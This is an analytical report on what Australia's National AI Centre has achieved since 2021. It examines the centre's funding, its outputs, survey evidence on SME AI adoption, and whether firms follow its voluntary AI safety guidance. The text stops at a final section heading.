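# What Australia's National AI Centre has achieved since 2021

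## What the centre was set up to do and what it has produced

The National AI Centre (NAIC) is the Australian Government's lead body for helping organisations understand and use artificial intelligence (AI) safely. It began in December 2021 inside CSIRO, the national science agency, and moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) in 2024. Its main audience is small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The centre publishes guidance, templates and case studies, runs events, sponsors surveys, and helps businesses find Australian AI suppliers.

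All of this is advice or promotion. The centre cannot make rules, fine companies or order anyone to switch off an AI system, and firms do not have to follow its guidance. Parliament and regulators make binding rules, so the centre can only have an effect by persuading businesses that use AI or the people who write the rules.

### From CSIRO to the industry department

The centre originated in *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), from the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, as the industry department was then called. The department cited a 2018 figure from the data-storage company Seagate that 63% of businesses had difficulty knowing where to start with AI. It tasked the new centre with coordinating Australia's AI expertise and addressing the barriers that SMEs face in adopting and developing AI. Four separate AI and Digital Capability Centres were to give SMEs access to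 AI tools, experts and training.

The government launched the centre within Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm. Data61's director, Jon Whittle, described the centre's role as bringing the country's AI expertise together, according to Electronics Online's *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2021). The government's hopes also included new investment and greater global competitiveness, according to the industry department's launch notice, *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*. CSIRO wanted the centre to be a focal point for international partnerships, and named responsible AI, diversity and inclusion, and "AI at scale" as themes. The first director, Stela Solar, started in January 2022 after running AI sales strategy at Microsoft in the United States.

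Solar's first big project was a tour between June and October 2022, when the centre held roundtables with 135 organisations from industry, universities, government and community groups. The National AI Centre's *Listening tour* groups what it heard into six messages. Participants wanted help for SMEs, broader skills, faster commercialisation, better connections between AI researchers and industry, more trust, and more publicity for Australian strengths. SMEs looking for AI help tended to go to whoever they already knew, so a firm that knew a software vendor got that vendor's answer. Few participants had heard of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the government had already published. People asked for practical guidance on applying them, and for a trusted, neutral voice.

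Solar wrote that these discussions became the foundation of the centre's strategy, and several later products meet requests made on the tour. The discussions are weaker evidence about ordinary small businesses, because the hosts were mostly universities, research institutes and AI hubs, which probably drew people already interested in AI. The tour also finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its account of small firms struggling to hire people who could plan, test and deploy an AI system dates from just before staff could open a chatbot in a browser.

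In mid-2024 the government moved the centre out of CSIRO. The industry department's summary, *Budget 2024-25*, presented the move as a way to integrate AI expertise across policy development, programs and outreach, with the centre as the "flagship organisation for engaging with industry". FinTech Australia's *Policy Update* that July gave members a similar reason, that the move would link AI advice across government. Technology industry groups called the budget's investment in AI "negligible", Information Age reported in *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*.

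Lee Hickin became director in 2025 after 18 years at Microsoft over two stints, including five as its chief technology officer in Australia, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. Solar also came from Microsoft, which sells AI products to many of the firms the centre advises. This shared background bears on the tour participants' wish for a neutral voice, though it is not evidence of bias. Hickin was still in charge as executive director, with Brett Szmajda as deputy, when the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026) held its budget hearing on 2 June 2026.

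A month before that hearing, the centre launched a website, ai.gov.au. In *A new front door for AI in Australia* (2026), Hickin introduced it as a place to turn many conflicting voices on AI into an approachable set of tools and practices. The first release was for SMEs and not-for-profits, according to Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use*. Some of the content came from a consortium that the industry department funds separately through its AI Adopt program for small businesses.

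### What the centre costs

Three budget announcements between 2021 and 2024 included money for the National AI Centre, but each combined it with funding for something else, so it is hard to say how much the centre itself received.

| Budget | Sum announced | What else the sum covered | The centre's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $53.8 million | Four AI and Digital Capability Centres | About $9.8 million, by subtraction |
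| 2023–24 | $41.2 million | Responsible AI Adopt Program | No split in the announcement |
| 2024–25 | $21.6 million | An AI advisory body | No split in the announcement |

The first row covers four years. Its $9.8 million is an inference, not an official figure. It is what remains after subtracting the $44 million for the four capability centres given in the minister's announcement, *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*. The second row comes from the industry department's *Announcing 2023–24 Budget*.

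The industry department said the third sum covered five years, while iTnews reported four in *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The average is therefore between $4.3 million and $5.4 million a year, including money for the advisory body, which the government later abandoned (Startup Daily, *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan*, 2025). The three headline sums add up to $116.6 million, but that total overstates the cost of the centre by at least the $44 million for the capability centres, and probably by a good deal more.

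There seems to be no public figure for the centre's current budget or staff. In the *Portfolio Budget Statements 2026–27* (2026), the industry department lists guidance through the centre among its minister's responsibilities, but its resource statement gives figures only for the department as a whole, with an average of 3,296 staff and about $1.1 billion for running costs and other departmental spending. Two other sums could be mistaken for the centre's funding. CSIRO had $47.3 million for scholarships in AI and emerging technologies, a training scheme that ran alongside the centre. A budget table from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also includes $29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute, a separate body in the same department.

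Judging by these numbers, the centre is a small organisation. A few million dollars a year is enough to fund guidance, events and research, but not visits by advisers to a meaningful share of the country's SMEs, so it would be unfair to expect the results of a program that funded such visits.

### What it has produced

The Responsible AI Network is the centre's main way of working with other organisations. It has seven "pillars" (law, standards, principles, governance, leadership, technology and design) and ten "knowledge partners". The partners include Standards Australia, the Gradient Institute (a non-profit that researches ethical and accountable AI) and industry groups such as the Tech Council of Australia. The centre hosts webinars with the partners and keeps a calendar of AI events, and the network promoted a national AI Week on 24–30 November 2025. The centre gives the number of partners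 on the network's page, but not the number of member firms or people at events. It also runs an event series called AI Industry Connection. It held one of the events in Melbourne in March 2025 with the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, and the industry department featured that event in its *Corporate plan 2025–29*.

The centre and CSIRO have published three studies of the Australian AI sector, two in 2023 and one in June 2025. The latest, *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025), draws on a sample of 1,533 companies that develop AI or actively adopt it, as well as patents, research publications, job advertisements and interviews with 15 people from the sector. AI-related patents rose from 170 in 2015 to 629 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of job postings listing technical AI skills rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, while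 Australia's share of the world's AI publications fell from 2.6% to 1.9% because output grew faster elsewhere.

These numbers are useful, but none of them measures what the centre has achieved. Most of the series start six years before the centre existed. Even comparing the 2023 and 2025 editions would be misleading, because Bratanova and colleagues used a larger database and a wider definition of AI in the second.

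The centre's AI Directory opened in July 2025. It lists companies, research institutions and consultancies that can help others with AI, and it replaced an earlier portal with the same purpose, as Pollock reported in *National AI Centre launches AI Directory and "ecosystem" report* (2025). The directory responds directly to the SMEs on the listening tour, who only knew to ask their existing contacts. To be listed, a company needs an Australian business number and must already have customers or partners. The number of listings would show how many suppliers want to be found, but not how many SMEs found one through the directory.

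The rest of the centre's output is surveys and guidance. The research firm Fifth Quadrant runs a monthly survey of AI use among SMEs for the centre, called the SME AI Pulse. The centre also sponsored the 2024 edition of Fifth Quadrant's Responsible AI Index, which scores organisations on how responsibly they use AI, and the 2025 edition, *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). In September 2024 the centre issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten guardrails for organisations that use AI, and in October 2025 it replaced them with the six practices in the Guidance for AI Adoption. It also offers a self-assessment questionnaire that Fifth Quadrant developed and the AI Impact Navigator, a framework for companies that want to measure the effects of their AI systems.

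### Activity and effect

Counts of webinar viewers, network partners, directory listings and website visits measure the centre's activity, not its effect, which is whatever firms or governments did differently as a result. If 500 people watch a webinar on AI governance, the count is 500 whether all or none of them change how their firms use AI. The counts are still useful because they show that the centre was active and reached people, and guidance that nobody opens cannot work.

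A second problem is that people who give an hour to a webinar on responsible AI probably care about it already. If a survey later found that their firms had better AI policies than others, much of the gap might have existed before the webinar. Attribution, meaning evidence that the centre caused a change, needs some kind of comparison. Researchers could compare firms that used the guidance with similar firms that did not, or look for a shift in a trend when the centre acted that has no other obvious cause. Attribution is difficult here because ChatGPT appeared before the centre was a year old, and almost any measure of business AI use would have risen afterwards even without the centre.

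The government's own reporting does not fill the gap. The industry department's *Annual report 2024–25* (2025) highlights two of the centre's publications, the 2024 index and the voluntary standard. The report's 18 performance measures are for the whole department and cover such things as grants, anti-dumping cases, science events for schools and radioactive waste, but none concerns the centre or the use of AI by business. The nearest is a target of 1.2 million technology-related jobs by 2030, the only one of the 18 that the department recorded as "not met". The centre is too small to have much effect on a national jobs total, so it should not be judged by that result. A fairer measure would be, for example, the share of SMEs that have changed a practice after using the centre's guidance.

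### The aims in 2021 and in 2026

In 2021 the government talked mostly about building an industry. The centre was to coordinate expertise, attract investment and make Australia more competitive, while also helping SMEs. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to ordinary users. The centre now describes its focus as "practical uptake", which means helping organisations move from curiosity about AI to experiments and then to use that adds value. Hickin says the new website is meant to give all Australians clarity and confidence about managing AI's risks and capturing its opportunities, and to filter a confusing field down to relevant tools and guidance. The industry department's *Corporate plan 2026–30* describes the centre as driving "safe and effective adoption of AI".

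The centre still lists support for Australian AI businesses among its functions, and the directory and the ecosystem reports serve that purpose. But attracting investment is now a goal of the wider National AI Plan, the government's December 2025 strategy, and the centre's part in that plan is mainly to spread the use of AI and good practice.

Both versions include help for SMEs, so the first test of the centre is whether more firms use AI, or use it sooner or better, because of what it did. The second is whether firms use its guidance. "Safe" and "responsible" have become central to how the centre describes its work, but these words mean little unless firms know the recommended practices and carry them out. A firm may adopt AI without following the guidance, or it may read the guidance and sensibly decide to wait.

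The third test is the centre's influence on rules, which is not on any list of its aims. I include it because the government moved the centre into the department in 2024 partly so that its expertise would feed into policy. Within months the centre had published its ten voluntary guardrails, and the government was consulting on similar duties that would bind anyone using AI in high-risk settings. Binding rules apply even to firms that have never heard of the centre, so a modest influence on the law could have more effect than years of webinars.

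## Has business use of AI risen because of the centre?

Australian businesses use far more AI than they did when the centre opened, but nobody has shown that the centre contributed to the rise. The best evidence of the rise comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). In 2024–25, 12% of businesses reported using AI, up from 1% in 2021–22, the financial year in which the centre began. ChatGPT was released between those two years, and Tom Lay, the bureau's head of business statistics, noted in *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* that the 1% figure predates it.

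The bureau runs its survey only every two years. For anything more frequent, ministers and journalists turn to the centre's own SME AI Pulse.

### How the SME AI Pulse works

Fifth Quadrant has surveyed 400 owners or decision-makers a month since May 2024, in firms with up to 500 employees, according to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*. It finds them through research panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. It weights the replies by industry, location and number of employees to match the national mix of businesses. If builders made up 10% of the replies but 20% of Australian businesses, for example, each builder's answer would count double.

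Each respondent picks one of seven statements about AI. Four describe some progress: the firm uses AI broadly, uses it in a limited part of the business, is implementing it, or intends to implement it within 12 months. The other three cover firms with no such intention, firms that are not aware of how to use AI, and respondents who answer "don't know".

The headline share of firms "adopting" AI seems to combine the first four answers. McMahon (2025) of Fifth Quadrant reported that in July to September 2024, the first quarter with published results, 35% of SMEs were adopting AI, 42% had no plans to and 23% were unaware of its uses. These shares add up to 100%, so firms that only planned to adopt AI were probably counted as adopters.

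The survey leaves out firms with more than 500 staff and owners who never join research panels. The second gap probably matters more, because people who answer online surveys are likely to be more comfortable with software than, for example, a builder who keeps invoices on paper. Weighting can adjust for how many builders reply, but not for how they differ from builders who don't. Respondents can also change from month to month, so the survey cannot track a firm from its first experiment with AI to regular use.

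### A real rise, then no clear movement

The share of SMEs adopting AI has risen by about eight percentage points since the first published quarter.

| Quarter | Adopting AI | Not aware of how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 35% | 23% |
| October–December 2024 | 40% or 41% | 21% |
| September–November 2025 | 45% | About 17% |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 43% | 19% |

Both figures for late 2024 are official. The industry minister, Ayres, announced 41% in *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI*, while the department's summary gave 40%, according to MLex's *AI adoption by SMEs reveals 'positive trend,' Australian government says* (2025). The last two rows come from *AI adoption insights*, an article Saadeldin (2026) wrote for the centre. The 17% is inferred from the article's statement that the latest figure was up two percentage points.

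The latest published results seem to be for the quarter that ended in February 2026. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* still cited them on 21 October 2026.

Some of this movement may be sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole population. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of replies. When p is near one half, the margin is about ±5 points for a month of 400 replies and about ±3 for a quarter of 1,200. The margin for a change between two quarters is larger, about ±4, because both quarters have sampling error.

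The fall from 45% to 43% is therefore well within the margin of error. The rise from 35% to 43% exceeds it and is probably real. The five-point rise that Ayres announced is less certain. Weighting widens the margins because a few heavily weighted replies can move the result. If weighting made 1,200 replies only as informative as 800, the margin on a change between quarters would be nearly ±5 points. The formula also assumes random selection, which a panel does not provide, so even these wider margins are too narrow.

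Single months are even weaker evidence. Saadeldin described adoption as having "rebounded" to 44% in February after a dip in January, but a change between two months needs to be about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Saadeldin also reported that broad use had reached its highest level in seven months, but one month in seven has to be the highest even if nothing is changing. In a speech on 15 May 2026, which Treasury (2026) published, an assistant minister put broad use among SMEs at 7%. In a month of 400 replies, that would be 28 firms, with a margin of error of about ±2.5 points.

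Saadeldin concluded from the growth in broad use that firms tend to expand their use of AI once they see its benefits. That may well be true, but the survey does not follow the same firms over time, so the figures could also have changed because a different set of owners replied.

### Why other surveys give other answers

Published estimates of AI use by Australian business run from 12% to about two-thirds. Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts.

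National Australia Bank (NAB) surveyed about 670 non-farm SMEs in November and December 2025. In NAB's *Embracing AI* (2026), 42% were using AI, 14% planned to and 44% were not using it. The centre's SME AI Pulse figure for the same period was 45%, 3 points above NAB's 42%. But if the Pulse still includes businesses that plan to use AI, the matching NAB figure is 56%, which is 11 points above the centre's.

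Treasury advised the Treasurer in 2026 that about two-thirds of businesses use AI in some form but fewer than one in ten describe their use as "significant", Information Age reported. The second figure may come from a Reserve Bank survey from late 2025, which found significant adoption at under 10% of businesses and moderate adoption at around 20%, according to Niesche (2026). The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA) used a similarly strict measure and found that 14% had built AI into their operations or services in a meaningful way, according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*.

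| Survey | Businesses covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Statistics, 2024–25 | Employing businesses of all sizes | Ticking AI on a list of technologies | 12% |
| SME AI Pulse, December 2025–February 2026 | SMEs | Some level of adoption, perhaps including plans | 43% |
| NAB, November–December 2025 | SMEs outside farming | Using AI now | 42% |
| COSBOA, reported September 2026 | Small businesses | Meaningful integration | 14% |
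| Treasury advice, 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | Any use | About two-thirds |
| Treasury advice, 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | Significant use | Under 10% |

The official figure of 12% is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Part of the gap is timing, since the figure covers the year to June 2025. The samples also differ. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026) describes a random sample of about 7,000 businesses with a response rate of 87.9%, which should include many owners who would never join a panel. The bureau's survey excludes education and training, which is part of one of the leading sectors in the centre's survey. It also listed AI as one of several technologies, so an owner who sometimes uses a chatbot to tidy up an email may not have thought to tick it.

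The bureau's sample is by far the best of these, so its figure is the best measure of growth since 2021. The figure still needs some care, because the bureau has redesigned the survey since then. The share of businesses using predictive analysis fell from 18% to 6% while AI use grew twelvefold, which is odd and may be a result of the redesign.

None of the headline adoption rates measures how much AI helps a firm. In NAB's *Unlocking AI Potential* (2026), SMEs rated the improvement to their operations from AI at 4.4 out of 10 on average. Asked where AI had helped most, 58% named staff productivity, but only 9% named profitability and 7% revenue. The share using AI in early 2026 was 40%, which NAB called broadly unchanged, so two surveys found little change over that summer.

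### Who is holding back, and why

Among SMEs that do not intend to adopt AI, about 65% told Fifth Quadrant that they distrust AI's decisions or strongly prefer to keep people in control, and 54% said that AI is not relevant to their business. Firms could evidently give more than one reason. Saadeldin lists not knowing how to use AI as a third barrier, at 19%, but describes that figure as a share of all SMEs, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

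Saadeldin called the lack of relevance "arguably the most addressable" barrier and put it down to a shortage of relatable examples. This may be right for many firms, but the survey answer does not establish it. A fencing contractor who says AI is irrelevant might change their mind after seeing another fencing contractor use it for quotes, or they might be correct. The 65% is also ambiguous because it combines people who think AI is unreliable with people who simply want to run their own business.

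Better guidance could plausibly help with distrust, and case studies could help with relevance. NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) asked SMEs what would encourage them to try AI or make them more confident with it. The most popular answer was a working example from a similar business, at 32%, followed by a free short course at 18% and a checklist of dos and don'ts at 13%.

That ranking would be useful to the centre, which publishes both case studies and templates, but NAB's numbers do not fit together. No sector in its breakdown put working examples above 29%, so the average could reach 32% only if the sectors missing from the breakdown scored much higher. A tool for analysing business data scored 17% overall but at least 21% in every sector shown. NAB may have swapped the labels for these two items. The figures for the short course are consistent.

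AI adoption differs widely between sectors in every survey. In the latest quarter of the SME AI Pulse, more than half of SMEs in services and in health and education were adopting AI, compared with fewer than 30% in construction and agriculture. In 2024, regional SMEs were also less likely than city ones to adopt AI, and more than a quarter did not know how it might help, compared with 19% in the cities.

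The exact rankings are less reliable. Manufacturing shared the lead in mid-2024, with 45% adopting. Two quarters later, the National AI Centre's *AI adoption in Australian businesses for 2025 Q1* listed manufacturing, construction and agriculture as sectors with high unawareness, and put retail among the leaders. In NAB's survey at the end of 2025, retail was second from the bottom at 22%. The centre reports on eight sectors, so an average sector has about 150 replies a quarter and a margin of error of about ±8 points. A sector's rank can therefore change sharply even if few firms change what they do.

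### Did the centre make a difference?

The SME AI Pulse cannot be used to compare firms that use the centre's material with firms that do not, because none of its published questions covers whether a firm has heard of the centre or used anything from it. One question covers commitment to "best practice guidelines" but does not name any. Adding one question would allow the comparison each month and show how many SMEs the centre reaches, though it would not prove that the centre caused any rise in AI use.

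The trend is also weak evidence of the centre's effect. The survey started more than two years after the centre did, so it has no data from before the launch. The centre released its Guidance for AI Adoption on 21 October 2025, in the middle of a quarter when AI use was 45%, and use was 43% the next quarter. This doesn't show that the guidance failed, because the change is small enough to be noise and guidance takes time to spread. The centre's website, ai.gov.au, opened after the last published quarter, so the results can't reflect it.

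The survey can detect only a very large effect. The smallest change it can reliably detect from one quarter to the next is about four percentage points, or roughly 108,000 firms if there are 2.7 million small businesses, as COSBOA says. A body as small as the centre could do worthwhile work for several thousand firms without visibly changing the survey's results.

Official statistics on AI use by business size give little evidence either way about whether the centre drove the rise. If it had, smaller businesses, its main audience, might have gained ground on large companies, which have their own specialists. AI use rose from 9% to 35% among businesses with 200 or more staff, but reached only about 11% among small and micro businesses. The gap widened in percentage points, but small firms' use grew by a larger multiple because they started from close to zero.

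Evidence from overseas points to causes unrelated to the Australian government. A survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 12 countries found that 61% of SMEs used at least one AI application, according to Inc. Arabia. The OECD reached the firms through online platforms and cautioned that they were more digitally advanced than SMEs in general, so the figure is not a reliable benchmark for Australia. But it does show that AI has spread widely among small firms that have never dealt with the centre.

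The recent lack of growth may not be unique to Australia either. The US Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 staff between December 2025 and May 2026, although use grew among larger firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The simplest explanation is that cheap chatbots made it easy for firms in many countries to start using AI, and the small firms that haven't started are harder to convince.

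The share of SMEs that do not know how to use AI is the figure most closely related to the centre's work. It fell from 23% to 19%, slightly more than the comparison's margin of error of just over three points. The centre may have contributed, but so may three years of news coverage and staff who already use chatbots at home.

### Other programs and the view from small business

The government also pays for other help with AI. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits*, the AI Adopt Program offers SMEs consultations, training and tools, while a Digital Solutions Program gives small businesses tailored advice on digital tools, including AI. Tarre (2026) reported in *SMEC AI launches national line to aid SME AI adoption* that SMEC AI, one of the AI Adopt centres, opened a free national phone line in July 2026 as a first point of contact. There seems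 to be no public count of how many firms the AI Adopt centres have advised, or how many then changed anything.

These programs make attribution harder, since a firm might phone SMEC AI, download one of the centre's templates and take a course before it buys any software. Even well-informed observers confuse these programs with the centre's own. In April, NAB (2026) described both AI Adopt and Digital Solutions as National AI Centre programs.

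COSBOA is less satisfied. Its chief executive, Skye Cappuccio, said in September 2026 that federal, state and territory programs "have merit" but that governments had not made the concerted effort needed to "shift the dial at scale". Cappuccio described owners as short of time and often unsure where to start, and wanted them to have industry-specific advice that is not meant to sell them a product. Participants in the 2022 listening tour had said much the same. COSBOA has asked the government to fund the next phase of its National AI Plan, with a focus on awareness and AI literacy. Cappuccio was criticising the scale of government help as a whole and did not single out the centre.

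The centre had accepted part of the diagnosis eleven days before COSBOA spoke. In *Building AI capability through collaboration*, Hickin (2026) wrote that many businesses still need support to build confidence and capability, and announced joint education sessions with NAB. As evidence that AI is "already paying off" for some, Hickin cited a NAB survey in which one in five SMEs using AI reported transformational improvements. NAB counted any score of seven or more out of ten as transformational in that survey, which also produced the average of 4.4.

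The partnership is a sensible way for a small body to reach more people, because NAB has more SME customers than any other Australian bank. But the two organisations plan to announce the sessions in their newsletters, so owners who already subscribe will hear first, and they may not include the time-poor owners Cappuccio described.

No auditor appears to have tested whether the centre's work is effective. The Australian National Audit Office, which examines federal agencies for Parliament, has listed the industry department's support for the safe use of new technologies as a possible audit topic. It has also found that the department's performance measures are too narrow, and that finding remains open. The finding concerns the whole department rather than the centre specifically, but it is consistent with the department's 2024–25 annual report, in which none of the 18 measures covered business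 use of AI.

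## Do firms follow the centre's guidance?

About a third of Australian organisations that use AI and have at least 20 staff say they have the centre's Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place. But the standard's practices were hardly more common in 2025, seven months after its release, than in 2024. Most of the evidence concerns this standard rather than the Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced it in October 2025.

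### From ten guardrails to six practices

The six practices in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) cover the ten guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) roughly as follows:

| Practice (2025) | Guardrails it covers (2024) |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | 1. Set up and publish an accountability process |
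| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7. Let people affected by AI challenge it; 10. Engage stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness |
| Measure and manage risks | 2. Identify and reduce risks |
| Share essential information | 6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI; 8. Share information along the AI supply chain; 9. Keep records so that outsiders can check compliance |
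| Test and monitor | 3. Protect AI systems and manage data quality; 4. Test AI before use and monitor it afterwards |
| Maintain human control | 5. Make sure people can control AI systems or intervene in them |

The centre credits three outside organisations, CSIRO's Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute, with extensive contributions to both documents. The Gradient Institute worked with the centre to develop the plain-language version of the new guidance and its templates, according to the National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements*, and more than 160 organisations took part in consultations on the detailed version. A Data61 team led work on the transparency sections, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*.

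The centre had always planned to extend the standard to AI developers, and it began updating it in late 2024. During consultation, technical experts and companies already advanced in AI said the standard was a useful framework, but most industry participants wanted something simpler that they could act on, particularly for SMEs. The centre therefore published two versions, a short one called Foundations for organisations starting out and a detailed one for governance and technical staff. In *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), the law firm Allens welcomed the "detailed, actionable implementation steps".

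When the centre rewrote the standard as new guidance, it removed the boxes of advice on dealing with AI suppliers and spread similar advice across clauses on contracts, testing and accountability. Participants had asked for more help with buying AI. The centre also left out four worked examples, including one about a manufacturer testing a system for spotting hazards in warehouses, though its separate case studies may partly replace them.

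Other parts became more specific. The old guardrail on human oversight mostly covered who is responsible and what training they need. The new practice adds plans for retiring an AI system and for keeping critical work going without it. Developers of general-purpose AI now have advice on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to assist cyberattacks.

The centre says it kept every practice from the standard, and it provides a table showing where each old clause went. Several of the clause numbers in that table do not exist in the guidance. For example, the table lists the clause on reviewing complaints as 2.4.2, but the second practice ends at 2.3.2, where the matching text appears. The numbers probably come from an earlier draft, so this looks like an editing error rather than lost content, but it is a nuisance for companies updating their policies.

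### Human oversight in a small firm

Suppose a firm with 30 staff receives 200 applications for a job and uses an AI tool to rank them. The short version of the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) recommends matching human oversight to the stakes, with mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. Hiring is clearly a high-stakes decision. The firm should make someone accountable for the tool, train that person in its limits, and let them override it or switch it off. The firm should also be able to shortlist applicants by hand if the tool fails.

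Suppose the office manager reads the top ten applications and picks five people to interview. A person has made the final decision, but nobody has looked at the other 190 applicants. If the tool marks down people with career breaks, the manager will never find out.

A better check would be to read some of the low-ranked applications as well. If the tool had wrongly marked down 19 of the 190, a random sample of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The centre does not prescribe a method of review, so a firm could follow its advice in good faith and still choose a check that catches no errors.

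Uptake has four levels. The owner may know about the guidance, say that the firm uses it, have a rule that the manager reviews applications, or have a review that actually catches mistakes. Surveys can measure the first three, with varying reliability, but someone has to check the tool's decisions to measure the fourth.

### What the Responsible AI Index can and cannot show

The Responsible AI Index mostly measures whether organisations say they have practices in place. The first edition, in 2021, covered more than 400 organisations and classed 62% as "Initiating" and 8% as "mature", according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*. Fifth Quadrant changed the scoring in 2024, so the 2021 results can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

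Under the current method, an organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices into five areas (accountability, safety, fairness, transparency and explainability), scales each area to 20 points and adds the scores. An organisation that planned every practice but had implemented none would score 50 out of 100 and be placed in the "Implementing" segment.

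| Survey | Organisations | Mean score | Emerging (0–24) | Developing (25–49) | Implementing (50–69) | Leading (70–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 index | 413 | 44 | 16% | 48% | 28% | 8% |
| 2025 index | 418 | 43 | 17% | 48% | 23% | 12% |

Both editions used online panels of people who make decisions about AI strategy in organisations that had at least 20 staff and were already using or introducing AI. This leaves out the smallest firms, many of which belong to the centre's main audience. The SME AI Pulse covers them, and about half of the AI users in it say they check AI outputs, but that does not show whether they got the idea from the centre.

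The two means are not strictly comparable, because Fifth Quadrant raised the number of practices from 38 to 45 to fit the ten guardrails. But the 2025 edition keeps all 38 original practices, in the same or similar words. Averaging the published shares for those practices gives about 31% implemented in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

Two Fifth Quadrant surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the standard. The company did the fieldwork for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) in March and April 2024, before the standard came out in September, and surveyed again in April and May 2025. The share of organisations with an AI risk or governance committee rose from 26% to 33%, and the share using tools to reduce bias rose from 28% to 39%. But the share requiring training for people who develop or deploy AI fell from 29% to 24%, and the share with specific oversight measures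 for self-learning or autonomous systems stayed at 23%.

The increase in the Leading segment from 8% to 12% is about the size of the margin of error, and the share of organisations scoring 50 or more barely changed. Newcomers to AI tend to score lower, which hides a little progress in the average. If the mix of newer and longer-term users had stayed as it was in 2024, the average for organisations already using AI would have been about 46 in 2025 instead of 44.

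These results suggest that the standard did not have a quick, large effect. They do not rule out a smaller or slower one, since seven months is not long for a large organisation to change how it manages AI. There is also no comparison group to show whether practices would have declined without the standard.

### Saying and doing

The 2025 index has no figure for how many organisations had heard of the standard. In 2024, 67% of respondents knew of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, but that is an older and much shorter document.

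The evidence that firms use the standard is that one-third told Fifth Quadrant they had it in place, which they could say without passing an audit. In the Emerging segment, 81% of organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines of some kind, but organisations in that segment had implemented only four or five of the 45 practices on average. Organisations can evidently have a standard in place and do little as a result.

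Organisations in the Leading segment were nearly three times as likely as Emerging ones to have adopted the standard. The standard may work, or companies with a head of AI governance may simply be more likely to adopt both the standard and the practices.

Organisations' claims about human oversight of AI differ from their practices. In 2025, 58% were highly confident that they had effective ways for people to control AI systems or intervene in them, while 23% had specific oversight measures. Fifth Quadrant reported this as a gap of 35 points, which probably overstates the problem. In the same survey, 37% of organisations had implemented a practice that matches the confidence question more closely, letting people intervene in AI decisions. That comparison still gives a large gap of 21 points.

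The centre has also misdated a widely repeated finding. When it explained why it revised the standard, it attributed to the 2025 index a "saying-doing" gap, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical use of AI but only 29% had implemented relevant practices. Those figures are from the 2024 edition and predate the standard, so they can't be used to judge how firms responded to it. The law firm Maddocks repeated them as a 2025 finding and said the new guidance aimed to improve them.

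### What the self-assessment adds

Nearly 250 organisations have scored themselves with the self-assessment questionnaire, an online version of the index. Their mean score was 44, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Of these, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended harm and model drift (changes in a system's performance over time), and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous or self-learning systems.

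The self-assessment and the 2025 index had similar mean scores, 44 and 43, but covered quite different groups of organisations. In the self-assessment, 31% of organisations were Emerging and 21% were Leading, compared with 17% and 12% in the index. Fairness was the weakest area in the self-assessment, while accountability was the weakest in the index. Leadership engagement was 53% in the self-assessment and 28% in the index. These differences do not support Fifth Quadrant's argument that the self-assessment's mean is a fair reading of the national picture because it is close to the index's.

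The difference is unsurprising because people chose to take the self-assessment. Some were probably proud of their AI governance, while others may have been worried about it. The index has a more controlled sample, but its respondents also reported on their own organisations, and many were senior people describing a strategy they were responsible for.

Self-selection may also explain why the two surveys disagree about overconfidence, since people who seek out a test may know more about their weaknesses. Respondents to the 2025 index rated their ability to build responsible AI at 7.4 out of 10, well above what their scores suggest. Those who took the self-assessment rated themselves 5.9 for using AI responsibly, which Fifth Quadrant considered close to their measured maturity. But the two surveys asked different questions, and neither rating uses the same scale as the index, so comparing a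 self-rating of 5.9 with an index score of 44 isn't enough to call the self-rating accurate.

The centre sponsored the index, and Fifth Quadrant runs both surveys. A low score suits Fifth Quadrant because the company sells responsible AI services, and it can also justify more work by the centre. The surveys did not show a rising score, which would have let the centre claim success. There is no sign that anyone adjusted the results, but an independent survey that checked a few answers against documents would be more convincing.

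### Company policies and other traces

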